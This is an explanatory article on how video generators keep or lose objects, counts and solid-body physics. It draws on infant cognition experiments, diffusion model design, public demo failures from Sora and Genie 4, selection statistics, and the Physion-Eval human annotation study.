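# Testing Video Generators for Object Permanence, Stable Counts and Solid Bodies

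## What the three tests ask and how video generators work

Text-to-video AI generators turn a written description into a short video clip. OpenAI introduced Sora, the best-known early one, in February 2024. MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai released in November 2026, makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound in a single run, according to Yang (2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*. Clips like these often pass for filmed footage, but the objects in them don't always behave like real ones. For example, a ball may roll behind a box and never come out, three cups on a table may become four, or a spoon may sink through the side of a bowl.

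How much this matters depends on the use. In an advertisement or a short drama, two of the uses that Yang lists for MAGI-2, a vanishing prop is a continuity error, and an editor can discard the take. Makers still compete on consistency, and Runway (2025) named temporal consistency among the main advances of its Gen-4.5 model. Such errors matter more in simulation. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Count Once, Carry Through* that when engineers use generated video to rehearse driving scenes or robot tasks, the number of pedestrians, vehicles or graspable objects defines the scenario. A pedestrian who disappears halfway therefore turns one test into another. The same errors affect training data, because if the labels list three cars and the footage shows two, a tracking program trained on the pair learns from an incorrect label.

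*Physically Viable World Models* (2026), a paper on AI for robots, concludes that current generators cannot reliably replace even simple physics simulators where accurate motion matters. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) suspect that these faults cause many others. A generator that lets bodies pass through one another cannot correctly show a collision, or an object falling when its support is removed.

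### Three properties and one scene

Object permanence is the principle that an object continues to exist while it is hidden or out of view. Testers can't observe this principle directly in a clip, so they score object persistence, which means that no object vanishes, appears, duplicates or changes identity without cause.

The counting test covers both count accuracy and count drift. Count accuracy is whether the clip shows the requested number of objects. Count drift is a change in the number shown during the clip that no visible event explains. Ma and colleagues treat a correct count and a stable count as separate requirements, and a generator can meet one without the other. For example, if a user requests three ducks and the clip shows five from start to finish, the count is wrong but stable.

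Solidity is the principle that two solid bodies cannot occupy the same space. A violation is called an interpenetration. It can be a pass-through, where one body crosses another, or an embedding, where one body is stuck inside another.

The three properties overlap, but a single scene can distinguish them. A red ball and a green ball roll behind a screen, which hides them from the camera (this is called occlusion). A moment later, the screen lifts.

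| What the clip shows | Persistence | Stable count | Solidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls, still red and green | kept | kept | kept |
| The green ball alone | broken | broken | kept |
| The green ball, and a blue one in place of the red | broken | kept | kept |
| One ball, fused from the two | broken | broken | broken |
| Both balls intact, after rolling through each other in plain view | kept | kept | broken |

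The blue ball shows why a count cannot replace a test of persistence. A program that counts balls before and after gets two both times, so it misses the error. In the pass-through, by contrast, all the objects persist but the physics is impossible.

The fused ball is harder to score than it appears from the table. If the balls merge behind the screen, the viewer sees only one afterwards and cannot tell whether the other merged with it or disappeared, unless the remaining ball is larger than before or half green. Lifting the screen also matters, because a ball that doesn't come out may have stopped behind it.

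### The infant experiments behind the tests

Developmental psychologists worked out much of this test design decades ago for infants, who, like video generators, cannot answer questions. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget covered an attractive toy with a cloth and found that infants younger than about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift a cloth and grasp a toy. He concluded that, for a young infant, an object out of sight no longer exists. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes how nine-month-olds find an object hidden in one place, then often keep searching there after the experimenter has hidden it somewhere else.

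An infant might know where the toy is and still fail a search test, because searching requires two coordinated actions. In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried tasks without search, such as watching whether infants' eyes anticipated an object's return from behind a screen. The results did not hold up. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) recounts the confounds and failed replications but credits Bower with the right idea.

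Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, found a cleaner way. They showed 21 infants a wooden screen swinging back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they stood a yellow box behind the screen, in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event it kept going through the full 180 degrees, and on its return the box stood there untouched. (The trick was a one-way mirror and a second, identical alley with no box in it. The experimenters switched the lights in mid-swing.)

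If the hidden box no longer existed for the infants, they should have looked longer at the 120-degree swing, which was new to them after many full swings. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible full swing. To check whether they simply preferred bigger swings, the researchers tested 22 more infants with the box off to one side, where it blocked nothing, and the overall preference disappeared. Infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials.

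The full swing is odd only if the box still exists behind the screen *and* the screen cannot pass through it, so the experiment tests permanence and solidity at once. Longer looking is evidence for both, but a failure to look longer would not have shown which was missing. Any test that uses a hidden barrier with a video generator has the same ambiguity.

Psychologists use a method called violation of expectation, which compares the response to a possible event with the response to a matched impossible one. The method depends mostly on close matching and on ruling out ordinary explanations for the seemingly impossible event. In an experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window but didn't appear in the window. Infants of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. The difference disappeared when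 the experimenters had first shown two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, because neither rabbit then needed to cross the window.

Karen Wynn extended the method to number in 1992 with a test of 64 five-month-olds, described in *Q & A*, an interview with her (Cohen, 1992). In the addition condition, an infant saw one doll on a stage, a screen came up, and a hand placed a second doll behind it. In the subtraction condition, two dolls stood behind the screen and the hand took one away. The screen then dropped to show one doll or two. Infants looked longer at the wrong result in both conditions. They also looked longer at three objects than at two after an addition. In *What representations might underlie infant numerical knowledge*, Uller and colleagues (1999) take this to mean that infants expected exactly two, not just "more".

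Infants may not be doing arithmetic in Wynn's task. Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*, repeated her procedure with 34 infants, who looked clearly longer at impossible outcomes (17.8 seconds) than at possible ones (10.4 seconds). When a toy that the hand had taken away was still there, 15 of 17 infants looked longer at that toy than at its neighbour. If the wrong total had surprised them, they should have looked longer at both toys, since both make up the total. Bremner and colleagues conclude that infants track individual objects and notice when one behaves impossibly. This is again the distinction between persistence and count, and it suggests that a system can produce a "counting" result without counting.

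The method has persistent critics. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) reran the swinging-screen experiment with more combinations of events and explained the looking times by novelty and familiarity alone. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, which measured pupil size instead of looking time, found evidence that infants had expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10 months. Paulus (2022) wants infant psychology to drop the method.

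Pooled results suggest that infants do look longer at impossible events, but the effect is modest. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 1,899 infants and found an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, or about two extra seconds of looking. Visual novelty had an effect of similar size, but different factors predicted it, which suggests that the two effects are distinct. The evidence on publication bias was mixed. For Wynn's task, *Babies and math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) found an effect of 0.34 across 12 studies but did not settle what mechanism produces it.

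Most of this dispute is about inferring what an infant thinks from its gaze. A generated clip requires no such inference, because viewers can see whether the ball comes back. Zhang and colleagues, who modelled some of their animated test scenes directly on Baillargeon's, make explicit that the infant watched an impossible event, while the generator has to produce the possible one. The dispute returns when researchers apply violation of expectation to the generator itself, by comparing the likelihoods it assigns to a possible clip and an impossible one.

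### How a diffusion generator makes a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video by removing noise in many small steps. Wan, a family of models from Alibaba, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and the paper *Wan* (Wan Team, 2025) describes its design in detail.

**Compression.** Raw video is too large to work on directly, so a separate network, called an autoencoder, compresses it into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can turn that grid back into frames. Wan's autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, and the generator then groups the latent's cells into two-by-two patches. An 81-frame video at 1280 × 720 pixels becomes 21 time slots of 45 × 80 patches each, or 75,600 patches in all. Other systems compress more. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) gives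 factors of 16 in height and width and 8 in time. Developers train the autoencoder to reproduce footage faithfully, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) points out that this goal does not explicitly reward capturing physical structure.

**Denoising.** To train the generator, developers take the latent of a real clip, $x_1$, and blend it with random noise, $x_0$:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

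Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and a text description, and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the clip. Training minimizes the mean squared error over the whole grid. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise, predicts a direction, moves a short way along it and repeats, often around 50 times. The autoencoder then decodes the result into video.

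That penalty weights every cell equally, so an error in a ball adds no more to it per cell than an equal error in the wallpaper. A ball 80 pixels wide covers about 25 of the 3,600 patches in a time slot, or under one percent. Some developers, including the Step-Video team, later train their models on preferences between finished clips, which could in principle penalise a vanished ball more heavily.

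The standard video generator removes noise from all the frames together, whereas a simulator computes one moment and then the next. When a ball goes behind a screen and comes out again, the two events are regions of the same noisy block. The generator denoises both over the same 50 steps, none of which moves the ball forward in time.

Attention connects the two regions by letting each patch gather information from other patches, weighted by relevance. Wan uses full attention across space and time, so a patch in the last frame can take information directly from a patch in the first. Each patch also attends to the words of the prompt, which is how a "red ball" appears in some places and not others. Other designs join the text and video into one sequence and apply attention to all of it, as *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes.

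In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this process in a small Wan model given a prompt about a bouncing basketball. In the earliest steps, each frame held several candidate positions for the ball. By about step 5 of 50, one position dominated in each frame. If an implausible position settled early in a few frames, it could suppress better candidates in neighbouring frames. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to how the model encodes position, which weakens attention between distant places and so favours a ball that stays still. They studied only one ball in one small model in detail, so the timing may differ in other cases. Other researchers have also found that layout forms before detail.

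By contrast, the physics engine in a video game keeps a table with a row for each body, holding its position, speed and shape. At each time step, it updates the rows and checks whether any two bodies overlap. A ball's row stays in the table even when the ball is out of the camera's view.

The standard generator has no such table and no collision check. Developers do not build physical knowledge into the architecture or the training method, according to Li and colleagues, so any regularity in the clips comes from the training footage. Without a table, the number of objects is harder to control. To estimate how many objects a partly generated clip contained, Ma and colleagues had to group patches by their attention patterns and match the groups to nouns in the prompt. On 30 prompts, that estimate agreed best with the finished video at step 10, by which time their edits had almost no net effect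 on the number of objects.

Prompting does not fill the gap either. *Physically Viable World Models* lists "extra balls" and "unrealistic physics" among the things the generator should avoid, and still reports that such models often fail to follow explicit instructions. *IMPACT* (2026) describes a system that adds a physics model to the generator. It first computes a path with a model of motion and collisions, then steers the generator along it, but the tests cover 100 scenes of a sphere meeting a plane, which are much simpler than a kitchen or a street.

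A generator can still succeed without a table of objects, because attention can link a ball to the same ball in later frames, and often does. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that the internal states of video diffusion models contain a readable signal of whether a clip is physically plausible, even where the same models' output breaks the physical law in question.

The choice of training footage may also matter. The Wan Team excluded clips with severe occlusion or too many subjects, such as crowded streets, because they hurt training efficiency and motion quality, but it allowed clips with partial occlusion. This filter removes much of the footage from which a model might learn what happens to hidden objects, though showing that it weakens permanence would take a separate experiment. For MAGI-2, Sand.ai instead kept as much crowded, fast-moving and heavily cut footage as it could,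 according to Yang.

### Text, image, clip or edit

A generator can start from more than a prompt, and the starting material changes what a test measures.

- In text-to-video, the prompt is all there is. The generator chooses the scene, the camera and the moment of occlusion, so two clips from one prompt may not be comparable, and a wrong count may come from a misread number word as easily as from a lost object.
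- In image-to-video, the user also supplies the first frame. If three cups stand in it, the starting count is settled and only drift remains to test. A still image does not show how fast anything is moving, though, so many different continuations can be right.
- In continuation, the user supplies an opening clip. Speed, direction and the contents of the box are now on record, which narrows the possible outcomes and often leaves one correct answer.
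- In editing, the user supplies a finished clip and requests a change to it. Much of the persistence may come from the source footage.

Some systems also accept reference material, images or clips that show what a character or product should look like without fixing the first frame.

The most controlled tests tend to use the richer inputs, while the clips the public sees and debates often start from text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compared four continuation models, three reference-to-video models and seven editing models, none of which worked from text alone. A good score in that comparison shows that a system can preserve a ball it was given, but not that it would draw two balls if a text prompt asked for two balls and a screen. Readers also can't tell from a product's name which task it was tested on, because one product may do several. MAGI-2, for instance, accepts a prompt with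 up to 20 reference files and can also edit a finished clip.

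## What goes wrong in public demonstrations

OpenAI published some of the first widely seen examples of these faults. *Creating video from text*, the page that introduced Sora on 15 February 2024, showed dozens of text-to-video clips and labelled five as weaknesses. The prompt for one asked for five gray wolf pups playing on a gravel road, and OpenAI warned that animals or people "can spontaneously appear", especially in crowded scenes. In another, archaeologists dig a plastic chair out of the desert, and the chair does not behave like a rigid object. A third shows a basketball going through a hoop and exploding. The prompt asked for the explosion, but OpenAI called the physics inaccurate and the "morphing" unnatural. The other two clips show a runner moving implausibly and a grandmother blowing out the candles on a cake.

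On the same page, OpenAI said it had "solved" the problem of keeping a subject the same while it is briefly out of view, by giving the model many frames at a time. Its technical report of the same date, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), says only that Sora handles such links across time "often, though not always". This weaker claim fits the clips better. In one showpiece, two pirate ships fight inside a cup of coffee. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes how the camera moves until the cup's rim is out of frame, and then the rim comes up out of the waves.

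The day after the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through the available footage, about eight minutes, in *Sora's Surreal Physics*. He was struck most by a disappearance in the plastic-chair clip. A man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt, the camera pans around, and the man in the tan shirt is gone. Like the lifted screen in the two-ball scene, the camera movement shows the place where the hidden man should be. OpenAI's label for this clip mentions only the chair, so the company either missed the disappearance or did not think it worth mentioning.

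Marcus also saw the wolf pups "wink" in and out of existence. In a clip of a construction site, a vehicle drives over pipes that look almost flat, and seconds later the pipes are stacked several feet high. This error is harder to classify because either the pipes grew after the vehicle passed, or they were always that high and the vehicle went through them.

### From the December 2024 release to the closure of Sora

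OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December 2024, which let people outside the company choose the prompts. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee reported objects that disappeared and reappeared for no reason, and walking animals whose front and back legs swapped places. Marcus thought this closely echoed his February essay. According to Benzinga's *Marques Brownlee Breaks Down How Google's AI Video Generator Veo2 Outpaces OpenAI's* Sora, Brownlee thought Google's rival Veo 2 was more realistic, though it still had trouble with complex scenes.

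In *Sora*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) posted the result of his first prompt, a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path. Halfway through the clip, the pelican morphs and cycles in the opposite direction. Willison didn't mind much, since OpenAI had built the product around editing and remixing clips rather than getting a usable one from a single prompt. His post is a small piece of evidence, but it is better than most from that month because he did not choose the clip from several attempts.

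Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In its launch text, *Sora 2*, OpenAI described a fault of earlier generators that it called overoptimism. They bend the scene to fit the prompt, so if the prompt implies a successful basketball shot and the player misses, the ball may teleport to the hoop. OpenAI said that in Sora 2 the ball rebounds off the backboard, and that the model's remaining mistakes often look like mistakes by the person in the scene. If that is right, persistence has improved, since a player's error can explain a missed shot but not a ball that jumps across the court. OpenAI gave examples to support the claim but no count. Notebookcheck tried a range of prompts and found Sora 2 better than its rivals at continuity but also "consistently inconsistent".

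The newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup ran a more systematic check, described in The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026). Reporters wrote nine prompts, each for a single dancer, and ran every prompt once on Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. They kept all 36 clips. Eleven had faults of motion or appearance, including sudden changes of clothing or hair, heads that turned separately from their bodies, and limbs that liquefied and re-formed. The reporters called this a significant improvement on their tests in late 2024.

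The reporters deliberately left out groups of dancers, so no clip could lose or gain a member of a troupe. The 11 faults therefore mostly concern whether one body stays the same body, which is the easiest case for persistence because the dancer is in plain view and the camera stays still. The scoring also limits what the test shows about objects, because one reviewer passed or failed each clip, with a second reviewer only when needed.

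Video generators still struggled with crowded scenes in 2026. *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope*, a review of ByteDance's generator, reports familiar continuity mistakes in *Jia Zhangke's Dance*, a short film made with it. The film is unusually smooth, but the mistakes appear in the backgrounds of its busier scenes. Its shots are very short, which leaves less time for errors to appear, and the editing makes them look like parts of longer takes.

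OpenAI has shut Sora down as a commercial video generator and kept the team for research on world models, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*. The shutdown makes it harder for outsiders to rerun the old prompts and check whether a famous failure was typical.

### Genie 4 and worlds that drift

In this context, a world model is a generator that a user can steer while it runs, for example by walking through a scene and turning the camera. Persistence is harder here than in a fixed clip because the user decides what goes out of view and for how long. Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft, was an early example of a world model. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that when the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis lost the surroundings and made new ones. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, the model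 he was writing about, partly fixed this.

Google staff later said at a conference for game developers that worlds in Genie 3 begin to lose consistency after about a minute, while earlier prototypes had stayed consistent for a few seconds, according to WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*.

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, with access at first limited to selected testers (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). The first limitation listed on Google DeepMind's own page, *Genie 4*, is that visual details and object permanence "can shift or drift over time". Google says the drift becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, and when the user moves through the scene. It also gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, but this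 is the length of a session and not a measure of how long objects stay consistent.

Viewers on the discussion site Hacker News soon found examples in Google's launch footage, and Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected three of them:

- A second castle appears in a dragon race as the camera moves. Google's prompt asked for "a huge castle", so there is probably one too many. But the camera may only have revealed a castle that was out of frame, in which case nothing popped into existence.
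- A castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds.
- A motorcyclist who starts without a helmet later has one. The prompt says that the driver wears no helmet and the passenger does, so the helmet may have spread from one rider to the other. This is a guess, but it would be the kind of error to expect from a generator with no separate record for each person.

As Popular AI points out, these are viewers' observations, not a controlled audit, but anyone can check them at the same timestamps in the footage.

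One prompt on Google's page asks for "exactly 2" pink axolotls, repeats "Exactly two axolotls, no more", and ends by telling the generator not to mix species or add legs. Whoever wrote it had probably seen videos with those errors.

### The recurring failures

The same few faults recur across these clips. The table gives one example of each, with the closest match in the classification from *Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025). The matches are approximate. *Skyra* presents a program that distinguishes generated video from real video and explains its verdict, so it needed names for the signs that a video is generated.

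| Failure | Example | Closest Skyra category |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | The man in the tan shirt (Sora) | Abnormal object disappearance |
| Popping in | The cup's rim coming out of the waves (Sora) | Abnormal object appearance |
| Duplication | The second castle (Genie 4) | Abnormal object appearance |
| Merging | Wolf pups running into one another and becoming one (Sora) | Object inconsistency |
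| Splitting | The same pups coming apart again (Sora) | Object inconsistency |
| Identity swap | The square tower that turns round (Genie 4) | Object inconsistency |
| Pass-through | A basketball crossing the solid rim of the hoop (Sora) | Interaction inconsistency |
| Embedding | A boot where a wing should join the body (Sora) | Interaction inconsistency |
| Count change | The changing number of wolf pups (Sora) | None |

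The wolf pups appear in three rows because people described the same clip differently. OpenAI wrote of animals appearing, Marcus wrote of pups appearing and disappearing, and *The future of AI video after Sora is impressive and flawed*, a press feature, describes pups that "merge and reemerge". Each description may be accurate for a different moment in the clip. A viewer often can't tell merging from vanishing when the pups overlap, as with the fused ball.

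The pass-through and embedding rows have weaker examples. The basketball example comes from Marcus's *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, which lists balls passing through rims among Sora's faults. A ball is supposed to go through a hoop, so the viewer has to see that it crossed the metal and not the opening. The boot is a detail that Marcus spotted in a clip of flying, and it could equally be a badly drawn body. In a showcase clip, two solids overlapping by a few centimetres are harder to notice than an object vanishing, so interpenetration is probably underreported.

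A change in count usually results from one of the other faults. Vanishing and merging lower the count, and popping in, duplication and splitting raise it.

The Skyra classification has three layers. The top layer separates low-level forgery, meaning faults of picture quality, from violations of physical or logical laws. The second layer divides low-level forgery into anomalies of colour or light, anomalies of texture, and faulty motion. It divides the violations into object inconsistency, interaction inconsistency, breaches of causality, breaches of common sense, and unnatural movement. The third layer consists of faults that an annotator can point to. Under object inconsistency, these are abnormal disappearance, abnormal appearance, and a person whose identity changes.

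The classification suits its purpose, but it would not work as a test of counting. A flickering colour and a vanished pedestrian are equally good evidence that a video is fake, but only the pedestrian matters in a test of persistence. None of the eight middle categories covers number, so an annotator would have to record a drop from five pups to four as a disappearance, and would have nothing to mark if the count were wrong but stable. The only named identity fault concerns people, so the tower would fit only under the general heading.

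In the study by Li, Zhen and colleagues, annotators watched each generated clip next to a matching real one and marked the type, time and place of every fault they saw. This method has an advantage over casual viewing because the real clip helped annotators avoid blaming the generator for ordinary compression damage. Even so, they struggled to identify precise faults in some of the best generated clips.

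### Whether more data will cure them

Marcus argued that most of the glitches in the first Sora clips are not in the training data, since nobody has filmed men vanishing behind other men. He concluded that they must come from the way the system reconstructs a scene, which he compared to unpacking a file that lost information when it was compressed. On this view, more data will not help. He added that there is no way to give such a system a rule like "don't just invent (or eliminate) objects" and guarantee that it holds.

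His second essay gave the deeper reason: Sora predicts pictures and, unlike a physics engine, has no list of objects to update. When a smooth image and a physically possible event conflict, he wrote, Sora produces the smooth image. The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds* recounts a similar objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called predicting the world by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure". It also describes a study whose researchers concluded that "naively scaling is insufficient" for video generators to discover fundamental physical laws.

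The first step of Marcus's argument seems right, but the second doesn't follow from it. A model that has learned too little often produces things that never appeared in its data, and more data or a larger model may make these errors rarer. Early image generators, for example, drew blurry faces that resembled nobody's, and that fault became less common. His point about guarantees is much harder to answer. Faults could become much rarer without anyone being able to guarantee that they never occur, and a low fault rate may be good enough for an advertisement but not for a driving simulation.

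OpenAI took the opposite view from the start, writing in the technical report that Sora's abilities, including object permanence, are "purely phenomena of scale", without any built-in assumptions about objects. As evidence, it showed samples made from the same prompts and starting noise at several stages of training, and quality improved markedly with more computing power. This comparison is better than most because so little else changes, but it shows overall sample quality, not how often objects vanish. OpenAI repeated the claim in the Sora 2 announcement, which a higher education blog reposted as *Sora 2 is here* (2025). There the company said that object permanence had emerged from scaling up the computing power used for pre-training, the long first stage of training.

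But more than scale changed between versions. Members of the Sora 2 team credited the model's space-time patches, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. New versions also come with different training footage and further rounds of training. The public record does favour OpenAI's side on the narrow question of whether the faults get rarer, since The Markup saw fewer of them than in 2024 and Google's worlds went from seconds of consistency to about a minute. But this evidence doesn't show which change was responsible, or whether the improvement will level off.

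Clips alone cannot settle the dispute because they don't measure how often generators make errors. One side claims that the error rate will fall, and the other that it will not reach zero. The clip of the vanished man shows that Sora could lose a person, and the clip of the rebounding ball shows that Sora 2 could keep an object in the scene, but the same generator can do both. Settling the dispute takes experiments in which researchers change one thing at a time, such as the fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) that Zhang and colleagues carried out with staged scenes.

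### What selection does to a showcase

OpenAI said that Sora generated its launch clips directly and without modification. That rules out retouching, but the statement omits how many clips the company made and discarded. Marcus called the clips cherry-picked for this reason, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference selecting clips makes.

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a generator's clips contain a visible fault, and that each attempt is independent of the others. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $f^n$, so the chance of getting at least one clean clip is

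$$1 - f^n$$

If 60% of a generator's clips fail and someone makes eight attempts, the chance of getting at least one clean clip is $1 - 0.6^8$, or about 98%. For a generator that fails only 30% of the time, the chance is more than 99.9%. A viewer who sees only the best of eight clips therefore learns almost nothing about which generator made it.

The effect persists across a whole page of clips. With eight attempts at each of ten prompts, the generator that fails 60% of the time has an 84% chance of producing at least one clean clip for every prompt. If its makers had to publish the first attempt at each prompt, the chance that all ten clips would be clean is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500.

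Even honest samples say less than people tend to think when they are small. Suppose a tester publishes ten first attempts and all ten are clean. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the one at which ten clean clips in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1 - f)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

The generator might still spoil about one clip in four. Showing with 95% confidence that it spoils fewer than 5% of clips takes 59 clean clips in a row, and showing that it spoils fewer than 1% takes 299.

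The Markup's sample of 36 clips is large enough to give a useful but imprecise estimate. Eleven clips were faulty, a rate of 31% with a 95% interval from roughly 18% to 47%. The interval treats the clips as independent, but they weren't quite, because four generators shared each prompt. The figures also pool the four generators, so the sample can't be used to rank them.

Shortening a clip is another form of selection. Popular AI notes that Google shortened its Genie 4 demonstration sequences. If faults occurred at random, averaging one a minute, a full minute would have no faults about 37% of the time, but a ten-second extract would have none about 85% of the time. Drift gets worse as a session goes on, so an extract from near the beginning would look even better.

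Critics also select clips, but they post the failures. If only 5% of clips fail, a critic who watches 100 of them has an over 99% chance of finding at least one failure to post. The most popular failures are also the strangest, which may not be the most common. A collection of failures shows what kinds of error a generator can make and is a good source of ideas for tests. Neither a showcase nor a collection of failures gives a failure rate. Measuring that requires a fixed set of prompts and a count of every clip, sound or faulty. Physion-Eval, a study with human annotators, set out to provide such a count.

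## What viewers and trained annotators see and miss

In *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators inspected 12,718 generated clips. The study started from 2,486 real clips, each chosen because it clearly shows one physical process. Of these, 1,734 are third-person clips covering 17 phenomena, such as rigid-body motion, liquids and reflection. The other 752 come from a collection of first-person kitchen footage and show hands taking, cutting, pouring and washing things.

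Five generators then remade the scenes. Each received the first frame of the real clip and a caption, so this was an image-to-video test.

The 90 annotators had degrees in science or engineering and went through six training sessions. Two of them examined each clip independently. A third, from a group of 38 senior annotators, reviewed both sets of notes and settled any disagreement. The annotators could play clips in slow motion. For each fault, they recorded the time to a tenth of a second, a category, a severity from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5, and a written explanation.

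They found at least one fault in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person clips. The published rates cover 10,944 of the clips.

| Generator | Third-person clips with a fault | First-person clips with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two columns. Wan 2.2 has the most fault-free clips in first person and the second fewest in third person. Zhang and colleagues suspect that commercial developers tune their models to look cinematic, which helps less with kitchen footage from a head-mounted camera. But Wan's lead in first person depends on the measure. Sora 2 averaged fewer faults per first-person clip than Wan (1.23 against 1.56), and the annotators rated its faults as less severe.

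These rates are far above the 31% that The Markup's reporters found in their clips of single dancers, even though four of the five generators were the same or close variants. Trained people find many more faults when they use slow motion and look at scenes chosen for their physics. A fault rate therefore depends on the scenes and the people checking them as well as on the generator.

I would not read 83.3% as the share of clips that a viewer would find broken, either.

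The count includes faults of severity 1, and some notes are about style more than physics. One annotator complained that the ripples in a sink were too regular, and another that a clip was "overly smooth". The experts annotated only generated clips, so nobody knows how often they would have found faults in real footage.

### How many of the faults concern permanence or solidity

The annotators filed each fault under one of eight headings. "Object permanence violation" covers anything that appears, disappears, duplicates or changes identity without a plausible cause, that is, any breach of object persistence. "Geometric / collision violation" covers both objects passing through each other and impossible shapes. In first-person clips, the two most common kinds of fault were permanence violations and "temporal coherence breakdown", in which an object stays but its texture or details change abruptly.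 In third-person clips, the most common faults were temporal coherence breakdown and implausible materials, such as a liquid that behaves like a solid.

The dataset's page, *Physion Eval*, previews 100 of the annotated clips, each under one heading (Physion Labs, 2026). Of the 81 first-person clips, 14 (17%) are under the permanence heading and 5 (6%) are under the collision heading. Each of these two headings appears once among the 19 third-person clips. These shares are rough because the preview is not a random sample and covers only three of the five generators.

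These figures are also too low, because annotators filed many similar faults under other headings. They put 21 of the first-person clips under temporal coherence, and the written notes for 14 of those describe something vanishing, appearing, merging or turning into something else. In one clip two slices of bread merge, and in another a banana becomes an orange. Adding these 14 clips doubles the share with a persistence fault to 28 of 81, or 35%.

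Interpenetration is also scattered across several headings. A fork that pierces a plate is listed under collision, a finger that passes through a tap under "contact / interaction failure", and a hand that clips through the handle of a pair of scissors under temporal coherence. The only third-person clip listed under collision shows a bridge with distorted perspective, and its note doesn't mention overlapping bodies. Reading the explanations is therefore a better way to estimate the rate of solidity failures in this dataset than counting the headings.

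None of the eight headings covers object counts. A piece of broccoli that becomes two and then disappears is classed as a permanence violation, which is reasonable, but a researcher studying count drift would have to search the notes for examples.

### What untrained viewers catch

The same team also tested 16 people with no training. It kept only generated clips with clear physical faults and mixed them with an equal number of real clips. It cut the first 20 frames from every clip, since generated videos often have telltale flaws at the start, and never showed one person both the real and the generated version of a scene. Viewers called each clip realistic unless they saw a clear fault, and made more than 12,000 judgments.

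To score them, Zhang and colleagues used Youden's J, a measure from 1950 for rating medical tests:

$$J = \pi_R - \pi_G$$

$\pi_R$ is the share of real clips that viewers called realistic, and $\pi_G$ is the same share for faulty generated clips. J is 0 for a viewer who guesses, because they pass both kinds equally often, and 1, or 100%, for a viewer who passes every real clip and rejects every faulty one. $\pi_G$ is subtracted from $\pi_R$ because a viewer could catch every fault by rejecting every clip.

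J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% for third-person clips, depending on the generator, and from 48.4% to 61.8% for first-person clips. The paper concludes that untrained people "reliably detect" physical inconsistencies.

J also limits the share of faulty clips that viewers can have passed. Since $\pi_R$ cannot exceed 100%, $\pi_G$ cannot exceed $100\% - J$, which is 63% to 75% for third-person clips and 38% to 52% for first-person clips. The true shares are lower if viewers rejected some real clips. For example, if they passed 90% of the real clips, they passed 53% to 65% of the faulty third-person clips and 28% to 42% of the faulty first-person clips.

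Because half the clips were real, the share of correct answers is $(1 + J)/2$. This is 62% to 69% in third person and 74% to 81% in first person, compared with 50% for random guessing.

"Reliably" is fair in the sense that viewers beat guessing with every generator, but it is too strong if it means that a viewer can be trusted to catch a fault. For Kling 2.5, the hardest generator in third person, viewers passed more than half of the faulty clips unless they also rejected over a quarter of the genuine ones, even though the researchers had selected clips with clear faults. Some of this leniency came from the instructions, which told viewers to give ambiguous clips the benefit of the doubt.

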